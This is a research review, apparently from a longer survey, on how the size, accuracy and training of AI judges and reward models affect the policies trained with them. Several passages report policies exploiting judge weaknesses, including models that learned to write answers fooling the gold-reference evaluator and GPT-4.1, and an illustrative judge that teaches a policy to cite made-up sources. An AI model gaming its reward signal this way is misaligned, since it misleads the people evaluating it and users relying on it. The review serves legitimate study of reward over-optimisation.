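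It also makes the policy results rather strange. On HH-RLHF, the implicit OPT judge had an accuracy of 52.1% and the implicit Qwen judge 52.6%, both barely above chance. Yet the policy trained on the OPT judge's labels had a win rate of 56.7%, compared with 56.9% for human labels, and the policy trained on the Qwen judge's labels had a win rate of 81.4%, compared with 78.8%. If nearly random labels do as well as human ones, the win rate probably measures something besides label quality.

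The supervised model used for comparison may be part of the reason. Before DPO, each policy goes through supervised training on the answers its judge prefers, so a poor judge could produce a worse starting model. If each policy is then compared with its own starting model, a policy trained with a poor judge has a weaker model to beat.

Afzali and colleagues also report different human baselines in two experiments that appear to use the same setup. When trained on human labels for HH-RLHF, a 1.3B OPT policy has a win rate of 64.4% in one experiment and 71.5% in the other, and Qwen2.5-7B has win rates of 61.8% and 71.1%. These differences of 7 and 9 points are larger than most of the effects of the judge in this study. The main results come from single runs.

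The benefit of confidence weighting itself looks more solid. Simply discarding the less confident labels also helped. On HH-RLHF, the OPT-1.3B policy had a win rate of 67.7% when trained on the most confident 30% of labels and 65.9% when trained on all of them. For Qwen2.5-7B, the figures were 71.3% and 63.2%. A small judge can be more useful than its overall accuracy suggests if its confidence indicates which labels are reliable.

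### Weak judges in online training

Afzali and colleagues report that in online DPO, where the policy writes its own answers, performance was substantially lower with the small judge than with a dedicated reward model. They attribute this to the growing difference between the policy's answers and the fixed set the judge had learned from.

This is the paper's most relevant result for iterative preference optimisation, because it separates labelling a fixed dataset from labelling the answers of a policy that keeps changing. A dedicated reward model can also differ from the small judges in its training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size. PairRM worked well for three rounds of SPPO, so a small judge can handle some change in the policy's answers.

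Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reward-aware Preference Optimization*, found a similar failure in an experiment where they could measure it precisely. They treated NVIDIA's reward model Nemotron-4-340B-RM as correct by definition, used it to label answers to 120,000 prompts, and trained a second reward model on those labels. They then trained policies online, starting from Llama 3 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, with either the 340B model or the second model as the judge. The 340B model was the evaluator in both cases.

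Their training method, reward-aware preference optimisation (RPO), uses the judge's scores for several answers at once. It turns the scores into shares that add up to one and adjusts the policy until its log ratios give the same shares. If four answers have scaled scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1, their shares are 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03. An untrained policy gives each answer a share of 0.25, so training pushes the first answer up strongly, leaves the second almost unchanged and pushes the other two down. Errors in either the order or the spacing of the scores therefore affect training.

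The table gives win rates against the starting policy. Some test prompts come from LMSYS, the collection of user conversations that the training prompts also came from, and the others come from AlpacaEval.

| Policy | Training | Judge | LMSYS prompts (%) | AlpacaEval prompts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | DPO, offline | 340B | 70.5 | 71.6 |
| 8B | RPO, online | 340B | 78.6 | 77.9 |
| 8B | RPO, online | imitator | 57.3 | 58.5 |
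| 70B | DPO, offline | 340B | 81.7 | 82.2 |
| 70B | RPO, online | 340B | 85.7 | 85.5 |
| 70B | RPO, online | imitator | 52.9 | 52.2 |

Replacing the 340B judge with its imitator removed most of the benefit of online training for the 8B policy and nearly all of it for the 70B policy. Training offline with DPO directly on the 340B judge's labels would have worked better. The imitator learned from those same labels, so it added no information about which answers were good, and the policy could exploit the imitator's errors.

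The larger policy gained more than the smaller one from the 340B judge and less from the imitator. This complicates the finding of Hou and colleagues that larger policies benefit less from reinforcement learning. A strong policy may still be able to learn much more from a judge that is never wrong than from an ordinary one. However, Hou and colleagues measured benchmark scores, while Sun and colleagues measured win rates against each policy's own starting model. The 70B results also come from single runs.

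Sun and colleagues also repeated online RPO with the 70B policy, starting each round from the previous round's result and using that result as the new reference model. The win rate on AlpacaEval prompts rose from 85.5% after one round to 93.8% after three. They ran the later rounds only with the 340B judge, which was correct by definition, unlike any real judge. The 340B judge would therefore have beaten its imitator whatever its own size, so the gap between them doesn't measure the effect of size. Measuring that effect requires imitators of several sizes trained on the same labels, as in Raychev and colleagues' sweep from 0.6B to 14B.

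## Generative judges from 0.6B to 14B tested against a fixed reference

Raychev and colleagues trained judges of five sizes to imitate one 32-billion-parameter model, then used the judges to train policies that write short stories. The 32B model scored the resulting stories. By its scores, larger judges produced much better policies, even when the judge had more than three times as many parameters as the policy. Judges that reasoned before answering were more accurate on test pairs than judges that answered directly, yet they usually trained worse policies.

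The 32B model is a gold reference, meaning the experiment treats its preferences as correct. Sun and colleagues used NVIDIA's 340B reward model in the same way, but with only one model imitating it.

### From Reddit votes to trained policies

The data come from *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025), which pairs stories that Reddit users wrote for the same prompt. The story with more upvotes counts as the better one, or the winner. Older stories have had more time to collect votes, so a pair qualifies only if the winner was posted later. *LitBench* also excludes stories with fewer than 10 upvotes and pairs with similar vote counts. The longer story still won 65% of the time, so Fein and colleagues removed pairs until length no longer predicted the winner.

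The experiment then has five steps:

1. The researchers fine-tune Qwen3-32B on 21,000 of these pairs, shown in both orders, to answer A or B. The result is the gold reference, which agrees with the votes on 79% of 1,000 held-out pairs.
2. The gold reference labels about 21,800 pairs of human-written stories for training the judges. Its verdicts replace the votes.
3. Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters learn from the new labels. Each size has an Answer-Only version and a Thinking version.
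4. Each judge trains a Qwen3 policy of between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters by online DPO, for about 460 steps.
5. Every 10 steps the policy writes stories for a fixed set of prompts, and the gold reference compares them with stories from other policies and other stages of training.

The main sweep pairs all five judge sizes with a 4B policy and all four policy sizes with a 4B judge, which covers eight of the 20 possible combinations. Testing each with two types of judge makes 16 runs. In each run, the judge labels about 88,000 pairs of new stories, roughly four times as many as it was trained on.

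The Answer-Only judges learned by supervised fine-tuning on the correct letter. The Thinking judges learned by GRPO, which had them write eight attempts at each comparison and rewarded those that ended in the correct verdict. For the 4B Thinking judge, GRPO raised accuracy from 60.0% to 83.2%, while imitating the reasoning of Qwen3-32B raised it only to 64.7%. A bonus for giving the same verdict in both orders of the responses had no effect, because it doubled the reward of every correct attempt in a group and GRPO's rescaling of rewards cancelled the doubling.

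### Elo ratings

Elo, a rating system from chess, converts many pairwise results into one number per competitor. If two policies have ratings R₁ and R₂, the expected probability that the first wins is

P(1 beats 2) = 1 / ( 1 + 10^((R₂ − R₁) / 400) )

Raychev and colleagues treat each policy checkpoint as a separate competitor and find the Elo ratings that best fit the gold reference's judgments. A lead of 100 points corresponds to winning 64% of comparisons, 200 points to 76% and 400 points to 91%. The Elo formula is the Bradley-Terry model on a different scale.

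Score differences are meaningful only within one set of competitors. For example, a 4B policy with a 4B Answer-Only judge peaks at 1,488 in the comparison of all 16 runs but at 961 in a smaller comparison with untrained judges.

The main summary of a run is the average rating of its five best stages. This is steadier than the single peak, but it doesn't show whether a run collapsed after doing well. Someone without access to the gold reference also wouldn't know which five stages to pick.

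### Judges larger than the policy

The table gives top-five-average Elo. The reported gap between the two types gives the Thinking figure in the first row.

| Policy | Judge | Answer-Only judge | Thinking judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 4B | 1,467 | about 1,326 |
| 4B | 8B | 1,513 | 1,488 |
| 4B | 14B | 1,630 | 1,437 |
| 8B | 4B | 1,645 | 1,402 |

With Answer-Only judges, the 4B policy scores 163 points higher when trained with a 14B judge than with a 4B judge, so the 14B-judge version should win about 72% of comparisons between the two. Most of the gain comes between 8B and 14B. The step from 4B to 8B adds only 46 points, a difference small enough that another random seed might change it a lot.

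For Thinking judges the best size is 8B, which finishes 51 points above 14B. They still benefit from size overall, just less regularly.

Raychev and colleagues summarise the 16 runs with a regression on the logarithms of policy and judge size. For Answer-Only judges, doubling judge size is associated with 136 more Elo points and doubling policy size with 176. For Thinking judges, the figures are 116 and 119 respectively. The regression accounts for 95% of the variation, but a high figure is easier to reach when fitting six coefficients to 16 single runs. The slope for judge size also isn't constant. The observed gain from 4B to 14B is about 90 points per doubling, so smaller judges probably account for much of the 136.

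A larger judge can partly substitute for a larger policy. The 4B policy with a 14B judge finishes within 15 points of the 8B policy with a 4B judge. Because the judge is no longer needed after training, a developer who will run the policy many times might prefer the smaller policy and larger judge. But if the policy and judge are limited to 12 billion parameters in total, the best split depends on the type of judge. An 8B policy with a 4B judge beats a 4B policy with an 8B judge by 132 points when the judges are Answer-Only, but loses by 86 points when they are Thinking judges.

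Reward models larger than the policy have also improved results outside story writing and on measures other than this gold reference. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes training a 7B reasoning model with reward models from 7B to 72B, and the largest gave the best Arena-Hard score after a correction for style. The 7B reward model tended to make answers longer, while the 72B one kept their length much more stable. Accuracy on a competition mathematics test was also about 3% higher with the 72B model.

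### Training the judge and loosening the penalty

Two other choices affected the results at least as much as judge size. One was whether the judge was trained on the gold labels. With policy and judge both at 4B, the policy peaked at 961 with the trained Answer-Only judge and at 476 when the judge was the original Qwen model. It peaked at 803 with the trained Thinking judge and at 542 with the untrained one.

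Training can matter more than size in other tasks too. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests judges that check answers to science questions against lists of criteria. One judge is a 1.7B Qwen3 model whose internal activations are fed to a small classifier trained on GPT-4o's labels. This judge raised a policy's score from 0.232 to 0.643, while an 8B Qwen3 judge that wrote its verdicts and had no such training raised it to 0.594. The 8B judge also took 10.7 times as long to compute the rewards.

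The other choice was β, which sets how strongly the DPO loss ties the policy to its starting model. In a separate sweep with an Answer-Only judge, lowering β from 0.1 to 0.002 raised the peak rating from about 378 to 1,122. The lowest value tested did best, although 0.02 did slightly better than 0.01. The size sweep used 0.02 throughout, so the larger judges did not have the advantage of a looser penalty, as the 70B judge of Ivison and colleagues did. It is unknown whether the small judges would have remained effective at 0.002.

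### Reasoning judges and direct-answer judges

At every size, Thinking judges agreed with the gold reference more often than Answer-Only judges did. But in policy training, the policy trained by the Answer-Only judge did better in seven of the eight combinations. The table shows its lead in Elo points, with 95% intervals for the top-five average.

| Policy | Judge | Lead at peak | Lead in top-five average | Interval |
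|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4B | −35 | −19 | −59 to 25 |
| 1.7B | 4B | +113 | +94 | 48 to 134 |
| 4B | 0.6B | +41 | +24 | −2 to 65 |
| 4B | 1.7B | +145 | +159 | 133 to 214 |
| 4B | 4B | +135 | +141 | 93 to 189 |
| 4B | 8B | +41 | +25 | −18 to 88 |
| 4B | 14B | +269 | +193 | 134 to 257 |
| 8B | 4B | +302 | +243 | 189 to 343 |

Five of the eight intervals exclude zero. The intervals come from resampling the stored verdicts, so they account for random variation in the comparisons but not in the training of the judge or the policy. The lead nearly vanishes with the 8B judges and returns at 14B. An unusually good 8B Thinking judge would explain both this pattern and its win over the 14B Thinking judge, and only a second training run could rule that out.

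Policies with Thinking judges also lost more of their gains, falling 130 points on average from peak to final stage, compared with 60 for those with Answer-Only judges. The decline began earlier for larger policies, possibly because more capable policies find a judge's weaknesses sooner. With a 4B Thinking judge, the two smallest policies peaked near the end of training, the 4B policy around step 320 and the 8B policy around step 130.

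Between steps 320 and 460, the 4B policy's rating by its own Thinking judge rose from 1,808 to 1,972, while its rating by the gold reference fell from 803 to 501. By the end it was slightly behind the policy trained with the untrained Thinking judge.

### A less accurate checkpoint of the same judge

Raychev and colleagues also saved the 4B Thinking judge at several points during its own training and used each version to train a policy.

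| Judge training steps | 0 | 50 | 100 | 150 | 200 | 250 | 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static accuracy (%) | 59.7 | 61.5 | 64.5 | 68.7 | 71.5 | 79.2 | 82.3 |

The judge checkpoint from step 250 trained a better policy than the more accurate one from step 300. The two have the same size, family, format and training method, so none of these can explain the difference. However, this is only one pair of runs, with 40,000 prompts instead of the usual 90,000, and the published plot shows smoothed curves. The result is a good reason to try more than one checkpoint of a judge, but it doesn't establish that judges generally get worse at this point in training.

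The DPO loss suggests one way a less accurate judge could do better. Let Δ be the gap between the log ratios of the two stories, with the truly better story first. A correct label gives the loss −log σ(βΔ) and a wrong label gives −log σ(−βΔ). These losses push the policy in opposite directions, and their gradients differ by β times the gradient of Δ. That gradient varies from pair to pair, so the total damage depends on which pairs are mislabelled as well as how many. A judge with fewer errors can therefore do more harm if its errors fall on pairs that move the policy a long way.

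The trainer may also discard different pairs depending on the judge. It counts an unreadable verdict as zero, so it can keep a pair on the basis of a single vote. Raychev and colleagues suggest both mechanisms as possible explanations but did not measure either.

### Does reasoning itself do the harm?

The experiment can't resolve this because the two types of judge differ in training method as well as format. GRPO rewards a correct final verdict whether or not the reasoning is sound, so a Thinking judge may have learned arguments that lead to the right verdict on Reddit stories but the wrong one on a policy's stories.

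*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) changed the format without retraining the judge. Its judges checked answers to medical and science questions in one of three ways: a critique followed by a verdict, a verdict alone, or a verdict followed by a critique. Verdict-then-critique gave the best policy in 12 of 16 settings, which seems to support answering first, since a critique written after the verdict can't influence it. But format by itself made little difference in the fairest parallel to Thinking and Answer-Only, which is critique-first against verdict alone. The verdict alone led in eight settings, trailed in seven and tied in one.

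*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite ranking. In a very similar design, Qwen3 judges learned from a gold reference, which also scored the policies. The gold reference was gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model that reasons before it answers, and most of the judges scored each answer from 0 to 9. By the end of training, the gold reference gave very high scores to policies trained with 4B and 8B reasoning judges, but poor scores to those trained with direct-answer judges of every size from 1.7B to 14B.

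The reasoning judges succeeded only if they had first learned to imitate the gold reference's reasoning. Judges that learned to reason by reinforcement learning alone, as the Thinking judges did, failed in the same way as the direct-answer judges. At 4B, the two kinds of reasoning judge agreed with the gold reference almost equally on test answers, scoring 85.9 and 85.1, where 100 is perfect.

The two experiments suggest that a judge works best for training when it reaches its verdicts the same way as the gold reference. Direct-answer judges did best in the experiment by Raychev and colleagues, where the reference answers directly, while judges that had copied the reference's reasoning did best in the one by Liu and colleagues. This is an inference, since the two studies also differ in their tasks and training methods. Repeating the story experiment with a gold reference that reasons would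 test it.

The high scores in the second experiment were also misleading, because a policy can score extremely well with a gold reference and still be useless to readers. The policies had learned to write answers that fooled the gold reference. The same trick worked on GPT-4.1, which preferred one 8B policy's answers to the baseline's in about 90% of creative-writing comparisons on a newer version of Arena-Hard.

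The two studies partly agree on the effect of judge size. In the experiment with gpt-oss-120b, policies trained with larger direct-answer judges peaked higher and declined later, but all of them had declined badly by the end. Those runs lasted up to 1,200 steps and had no KL penalty. The story runs stopped after about 460 steps, so their Answer-Only judges may look stable partly because training ended early.

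### Doubts about the gold reference

All the story results above depend on one model's judgments. It agrees with Reddit votes on 79% of human-written pairs, but nobody has measured how well it agrees with people on stories by a trained policy. An experiment in *LitBench* suggests that such agreement is hard to achieve. An 8B judge trained on the Reddit votes picked the best and worst of 64 stories that GPT models had written for each of 40 prompts. Human readers preferred its best story 57% of the time and its worst 41%, a small gap between the top and bottom of a ranking of 64.

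In one check, Raychev and colleagues used a different, much larger model, Qwen3-235B, to compare the best stage of the Answer-Only run with the best stage of the Thinking run. They used 40 prompts for each of two judge sizes. The expected wins below are calculated from the gaps in peak Elo.

| Judge size, with a 4B policy | Answer-Only wins expected from Elo | Answer-Only wins observed |
|---|---|---|
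| 4B | 27 of 40 | 17 of 40 |
| 14B | 33 of 40 | 25 of 40 |
| Both | 60 of 80 | 42 of 80 |

The researchers call the result inconclusive because 42 wins in 80 is compatible with no difference or a modest one in either direction. However, the 95% interval for the win rate, 42% to 63%, is well below the 75% that the Elo ratings imply. Most of the advantage of Answer-Only judges therefore disappears, at least for this second model.

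One plausible reason is that the gold reference and the Answer-Only judges are all Qwen3 models fine-tuned in the same way. On unfamiliar text they may all fall back on similar preferences from their original training, which would make them agree even when they are wrong. Comparing the gold reference with the original Qwen3-32B on early and late policy stories would show whether the gold reference's verdicts drift towards those of the original model.

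Language models are known to be biased when they evaluate models related to them. *Preference Leakage* (2025) measures how strongly an evaluator favours models trained on text written by the evaluator or a related model. The average bias was 23.6% when the evaluator had written the training text, 8.9% when the writer came from the same series, and 2.8% when it came from a different series of the same family. These figures don't transfer directly to the story experiment, because its policies learned from verdicts rather than another model's text. A bias that helps all the policies equally would also leave their ranking unchanged.

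Elo is also limited, because it doesn't measure how much a policy repeats itself across prompts. In the run with a 4B policy and a 4B Answer-Only judge, 94% of the stories at the peak had the same opening line. The gold reference compares two stories for one prompt at a time, so it can't detect this repetition, which anyone would notice after reading ten of the stories.

The trained judges were tested only on creative writing, with one model family and one run per setting. Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) show in *Rubric Curriculum RL* that human checks are feasible in this domain. They trained a 4B Qwen3 policy with a frozen copy of itself as the judge, and people preferred the trained policy's writing to the original's in 70.5% of comparisons. The judge compared stories on one criterion at a time. Every 100 steps, the researchers added a new criterion and gave it half the weight,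 so that the policy never had a fixed target to exploit for long. Their experiment didn't vary the judge's size, but it shows that a judge no larger than the policy, with no extra training, can produce gains that readers notice.

### Why judge size matters more here than in win-rate studies

The regression predicts a gain of 272 Elo points when an Answer-Only judge becomes four times larger. In the comparison of 2B and 8B judges, the largest gain in length-controlled win rate under GPT-4 Turbo was equivalent to only about 25 Elo points. The gap is too large to be explained by the choice between Elo and win rates.

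The most important difference between the story experiment and the win-rate studies is probably what scores the policy. In the story experiment, the gold reference both labels the judges' training data and scores the policy, so the policy scores higher for matching even the arbitrary preferences that a larger judge copies. In the win-rate studies, a judge learns from one source of preferences and a GPT-4 model scores the policy, so better imitation of that source helps only where its preferences agree with the GPT-4 model's.

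A larger judge also has more to learn from these labels, because they come from a frozen model whose verdicts follow a fixed rule, which the judge can keep learning to imitate more exactly. By contrast, Fein and colleagues found no significant improvement with size among direct-answer generative judges trained on the Reddit votes, perhaps because of the kind of label noise that Hou and colleagues suspected in their chat data.

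The judges here also come from one model family, unlike the Gemma and Llama judges in the 2B and 8B comparison. Online training gives a small judge's faults more time to appear than three rounds do.

The first two explanations suggest that the measured benefit of size would shrink if people or an unrelated model scored the stories. The check with Qwen3-235B compared Answer-Only judges with Thinking judges, and nobody has yet compared policies trained with 4B and 14B judges in the same way.

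## Whether a judge's benchmark accuracy predicts the model it trains

Larger judges usually score higher on tests of judging, and developers often choose a judge by such a score. But in the story experiment, the reasoning judges were more accurate than the direct-answer judges and still mostly trained worse policies. Other studies have compared many judges' test scores with the quality of the policies they train. They found that a low score fairly reliably predicts a poor policy, but differences between high scores predict little about policy quality.

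### Accuracy, size and training data

*Nemotron-Cascade* measures the effect of judge size while holding most other factors fixed. It trains Bradley-Terry judges from four Qwen2.5 chat models on a mix of about 82,000 labelled pairs.

| | 7B | 14B | 32B | 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, overall | 91.98 | 93.22 | 93.56 | 95.15 |
| RewardBench, difficult chat | 85.09 | 87.72 | 89.04 | 89.69 |

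Increasing the parameter count tenfold cut the overall error rate from 8.0% to 4.9%. The starting model also mattered. A 14B judge built on the newer Qwen3 scored 91.72, slightly below the 7B judge built on Qwen2.5.

The researchers found that judges with low RewardBench scores typically produced poor policies, but that the highest scorer didn't necessarily produce the best one. They suspect that scores above 90 are too close to the ceiling to be informative, and that a judge's bias toward long answers matters more at that level. Their training runs support this. With the 7B judge, training collapsed after about 350 steps, and averaging the loss differently and limiting extreme rewards extended this only to 950. With the 72B judge, training was stable without these changes. The two judges trained different policies, so the comparison is loose, but such a difference would be hard to predict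 from a three-point gap on RewardBench.

Better training data can improve a judge's accuracy more than a larger model can. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor to RewardBench with 1,865 prompts, most of them real user queries that earlier benchmarks had not used. In most categories the judge must pick the one good answer out of four, so guessing scores 25%. Judges score about 20 points lower on it than on the original.

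| Judge | Size | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2, on Llama 3.1 | 8B | 84.1 |
| LMUnit, on Qwen2.5 | 72B | 82.1 |
| LMUnit, on Llama 3.1 | 70B | 80.5 |
| INF-ORM, on Llama 3.1 | 70B | 76.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, on Llama 3.2 | 3B | 74.7 |
| Skywork-Reward, first version, on Llama 3.1 | 8B | 73.1 |

The top judge in this 2025 ranking has 8 billion parameters. It scores 11 points higher than Skywork's earlier 8B judge, which was also built on Llama 3.1, and the main change between the two versions was better-curated preference data. By comparison, among the judges that Malik and colleagues trained themselves, the best 70B judge scored 3.3 points higher than the best 8B judge. Size still helps within the V2 series, where the judge built on Qwen3-8B scores 78.4 and the one built on Qwen3-4B scores 75.5.

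### Nine judges and 12,190 human votes

In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) tested most directly whether a judge's benchmark accuracy predicts the quality of the model it trains. They trained the same chat model separately with each of nine judges and had people rank the resulting models, which avoids the biases of a GPT-4 evaluator.

The policy, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, generated 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts. Most of the prompts came from Chatbot Arena, with 500 each from a mathematics test and a general knowledge test. Each judge scored all the answers. Its highest-scoring answer to each prompt became the preferred answer, and the rejected answer came from a randomly chosen rank, which was the same for every judge. Separate DPO runs, one on each judge's pairs, produced nine policies. Over six days in September 2024, users of Chatbot Arena cast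 12,190 votes in blind comparisons of these policies with one another and with three unmodified Llama models.

The table shows the result next to two measures of each judge's accuracy. The first is how often the judge agreed with earlier Chatbot Arena votes on answers by 20 leading chat models. The second is how often it preferred a correct answer to an incorrect one from the same model, averaged over five tests.

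| Judge | Size | Agreement with human votes (%) | Correct over incorrect (%) | Arena Score of its policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM | 70B | 66.6 | 69 | 1,216 |
| Athene-RM | 8B | 64.6 | 62 | 1,209 |
| InternLM2-Reward | 7B | 62.1 | 60 | 1,204 |
| OffsetBias-RM | 8B | 59.1 | 64 | 1,200 |
| ArmoRM | 8B | 60.6 | 61 | 1,189 |
| None (untrained policy) | – | – | – | 1,178 |
| Skywork-Reward, on Llama 3.1 | 8B | 62.4 | 61 | 1,176 |
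| Skywork-Reward, on Gemma 2 | 27B | 56.6 | 56 | 1,173 |
| InternLM2-Reward | 20B | 61.0 | 63 | 1,173 |
| Nemotron-4-Reward | 340B | 59.3 | 61 | 1,172 |

Arena Scores work like Elo ratings, so the best policy should beat the worst in about 56% of comparisons. Each score has a 95% interval of roughly 10 points either way. Training with four of the nine judges produced no measurable improvement over the untrained model, although all nine were popular and recent and had done well on RewardBench.

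Judge size has no clear relation to the Arena Score of the trained policy. The policy trained with the 70B judge scored highest and the one trained with the 340B judge scored lowest. The correlation between the logarithm of judge size and the Arena Score is about −0.3, or close to zero without the 340B judge. Two judge families appear at two sizes, which allows a fairer comparison. The policy trained with the 70B Athene judge scored 7 points higher than the one trained with the 8B version, a difference well within the margin of error. With InternLM2, the policy trained with the 20B judge scored 31 points lower than the one trained with the 7B judge, which is well outside the margin of error.

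A judge's agreement with individual human votes predicted the final ranking of the trained models better than any other measure. Frick and colleagues report a correlation of 0.77 between their benchmark and the ranking, rising to 0.80 when they scored each judge by its weaker categories of prompt instead of its average. They suggest that a policy can exploit a judge's weakness in any one category. With only nine judges, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.77 runs from about 0.2 to 0.95. Accuracy at telling correct answers from incorrect ones was a weaker predictor overall, and mathematics was the most predictive of the five subjects tested. RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the ranking.

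That negative correlation isn't evidence that accuracy does harm, because Frick and colleagues deliberately chose judges that already scored well on RewardBench. The differences between them were small and could easily reflect how closely each developer had tuned a judge to that benchmark. Malik and colleagues saw a hint of such tuning. Scores on the old and new versions of RewardBench agreed less closely for other developers' judges than for those Malik's team had trained.

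How well a judge ranked whole models did not predict how well the policy it trained would perform. Frick and colleagues had each judge rank the 20 chat models by how often it preferred their answers, then compared this with the human ranking. The 27B Skywork judge had a rank correlation of 0.95, slightly above the 70B Athene judge's 0.93. Yet it had the lowest accuracy of the nine judges on individual pairs, and its policy finished near the bottom. When a judge ranks whole models, its mistakes on individual answers largely average out over hundreds of comparisons. DPO learns from the individual pairs, including the mistakes, so a judge that ranks models well can still be a poor source of training labels.

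### What the voters rewarded

The ranking may partly reflect a preference for long answers. Frick and colleagues included a baseline called NaiveVerbosityModel, which evidently just picks the longer answer. It agreed with 59.8% of the human votes, a higher share than three of the nine judges managed, including the 340B one. But on pairs where people preferred the shorter answer, the 340B judge was the most accurate, at 62.7%, compared with 55.8% for the 70B Athene judge. Similarly, the 20B InternLM2 judge was better than the 7B version at recognising the winning answer when it was the shorter one (52.4% against 45.8%) and at recognising correct answers, but worse at predicting the votes overall.

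The larger judges in these two cases may therefore have trained policies that gave shorter answers and lost votes as a result. The published results don't include the policies' answer lengths, so this is unconfirmed. It probably isn't the whole explanation, because adjusting the votes for style lowered the correlation with human-preference accuracy only slightly.

The experiment also omits most of the difficulties of iterative training. All the answers came from the starting model, so no judge labelled answers from a policy already trained on its labels. Frick and colleagues warn that online methods may require different qualities in a judge.

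### Choosing answers and training on them

Malik and colleagues compared using the same kind of judge for best-of-n sampling and for PPO. For best-of-n sampling, an 8B model, Tülu 3, generated 16 answers to each prompt. PPO started from the same model.

*RewardBench 2* reports a test of 113 judges in best-of-n sampling on seven benchmarks covering mathematics, coding, factual knowledge, reasoning and chat. The correlation between a judge's RewardBench 2 score and the average quality of the answers it chose was 0.87. *RM-Bench* also reports that judges with higher scores on its benchmark chose better answers to mathematics and coding problems. These results are expected because best-of-n sampling is nearly the same task as the judge benchmarks. The judge compares finished answers from a fixed model, and its choices don't affect the next set.

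The PPO runs used 17 judges and started from a policy that averaged 54.1 on nine tests. The weakest judges produced noticeably worse policies, but accuracy had hardly any effect among judges that scored between 49.8 and 68.5 on RewardBench 2. These judges all brought the policy's average to about 60, roughly the same as a Tülu 3 model trained with DPO on the preference data. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) had already noted that a good policy often doesn't require a perfectly accurate reward model.

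The reporting method may exaggerate this plateau. For each judge, Malik and colleagues report the policy's best intermediate checkpoint across a range of settings. If a weaker judge's policy peaked early and then declined, they would still report the peak. They also measured mostly knowledge, reasoning and instruction following, where a preference judge has limited influence.

Some judges with high scores produced policies well below the plateau, and these judges were mismatched with the policy in one of two ways. In the first group, the policy was an early version of Tülu 3 and the judges were built on Llama-3.1-Instruct, a different line of models. Both lines share the base model Llama 3.1 and differ only in their later training, but several of the most accurate judges barely improved the policy, and a weaker KL penalty didn't help. In the second group, the judge was trained on Skywork's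 prompts and the policy on Tülu's.

*Nemotron-Cascade* reports the same problem with unfamiliar prompts, which often destabilised training or made it collapse. Training the policy only on prompts from the judge's preference data avoided this. Unfamiliar prompts might also explain why neither Skywork judge helped the policy in the experiment with human votes.

The importance of shared ancestry is less certain. In the human-vote experiment, the policy didn't improve when trained with the 8B Skywork judge, although both were built on Llama 3.1. The unrelated 7B InternLM2 judge came third. That experiment used DPO on the starting model's answers, which leaves less room than PPO for a judge's errors to misdirect training. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply a high-scoring judge's recipe to their own model instead of using the published judge directly.

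### When the more accurate judge trains the worse policy

In *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) found that policy quality can fall, not just plateau, when the judge is more accurate. They trained reward models of varying accuracy from Longformer, a 2020 language model, and used them to improve answers to questions from the QA-FEEDBACK dataset. Separate experiments rewarded relevance, factual accuracy and completeness. In all three, moderately accurate reward models produced better policies than the most accurate ones.

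The models were small and old, and each reward covered a single narrow quality, so the result may not carry over to general chat judges. But Raychev and colleagues saw something similar when an earlier, less accurate version of their 4B reasoning judge trained a better policy than a later version did. A difference in model size doesn't explain either result.

If benchmark accuracy is a poor predictor of policy performance, the benchmarks themselves may be part of the reason. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) points out that researchers commonly measure accuracy on a fixed set of preferences without having established that it predicts how a policy will perform. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) report in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization* that scores on existing benchmarks correlate only weakly with the performance of the resulting policies.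 They compared benchmark designs by how well each predicted over-optimisation.

Tests were more predictive when the good and bad answers differed in little besides correctness, so that a judge couldn't succeed by recognising style. It also helped to have many answers of both kinds for each prompt, and to draw the answers from many different models. Kim and colleagues caution against designing a test solely to predict over-optimisation, because the tests that predicted it best were worse at predicting some other aspects of performance.

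### Different mistakes behind the same score

Ai2's *RewardBench* contains both sampled and hand-picked answers from a range of models. A judge used to train a model instead compares several attempts by that one model, which tend to resemble each other and share the same faults. Choosing between such similar answers may require quite different abilities from distinguishing a strong model's answer from a weak one's.

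The story experiment suggested that which pairs a judge gets wrong matters as well as how many. Suppose Judge A is wrong at random on 10% of pairs of every kind. Judge B is right on every ordinary pair but always prefers an answer that cites a made-up source to one that doesn't. In the test set, 5% of pairs contain one answer of each type.

| Share of pairs with a made-up source in one answer | Accuracy of judge A (%) | Accuracy of judge B (%) |
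|---|---|---|
| 5% (test set) | 90 | 95 |
| 20% (early in training) | 90 | 80 |
| 40% (later in training) | 90 | 60 |

Judge B scores higher on the test set, but its mistakes all teach the policy to invent sources, whereas judge A's mistakes push the policy in no particular direction and partly cancel out. As the policy invents sources more often, more pairs contain them, and judge B's accuracy falls.

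A larger judge can have a greater advantage in training than its benchmark score suggests. *Nemotron-Cascade* reports that its smaller judges were more influenced by the style of an answer, and that the 72B judge handled unfamiliar answers from the policy better. In the example, that would make the large judge more like judge A. But size doesn't guarantee this advantage, as the 20B InternLM2 judge shows.

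### Equal on familiar answers, unequal on new ones

Real judges can differ in this way even when they start from the same model and are trained on the same data. In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) compared ordinary Bradley-Terry judges, which they call explicit reward models, with implicit judges trained by DPO. Tao and Li used the implicit kind.

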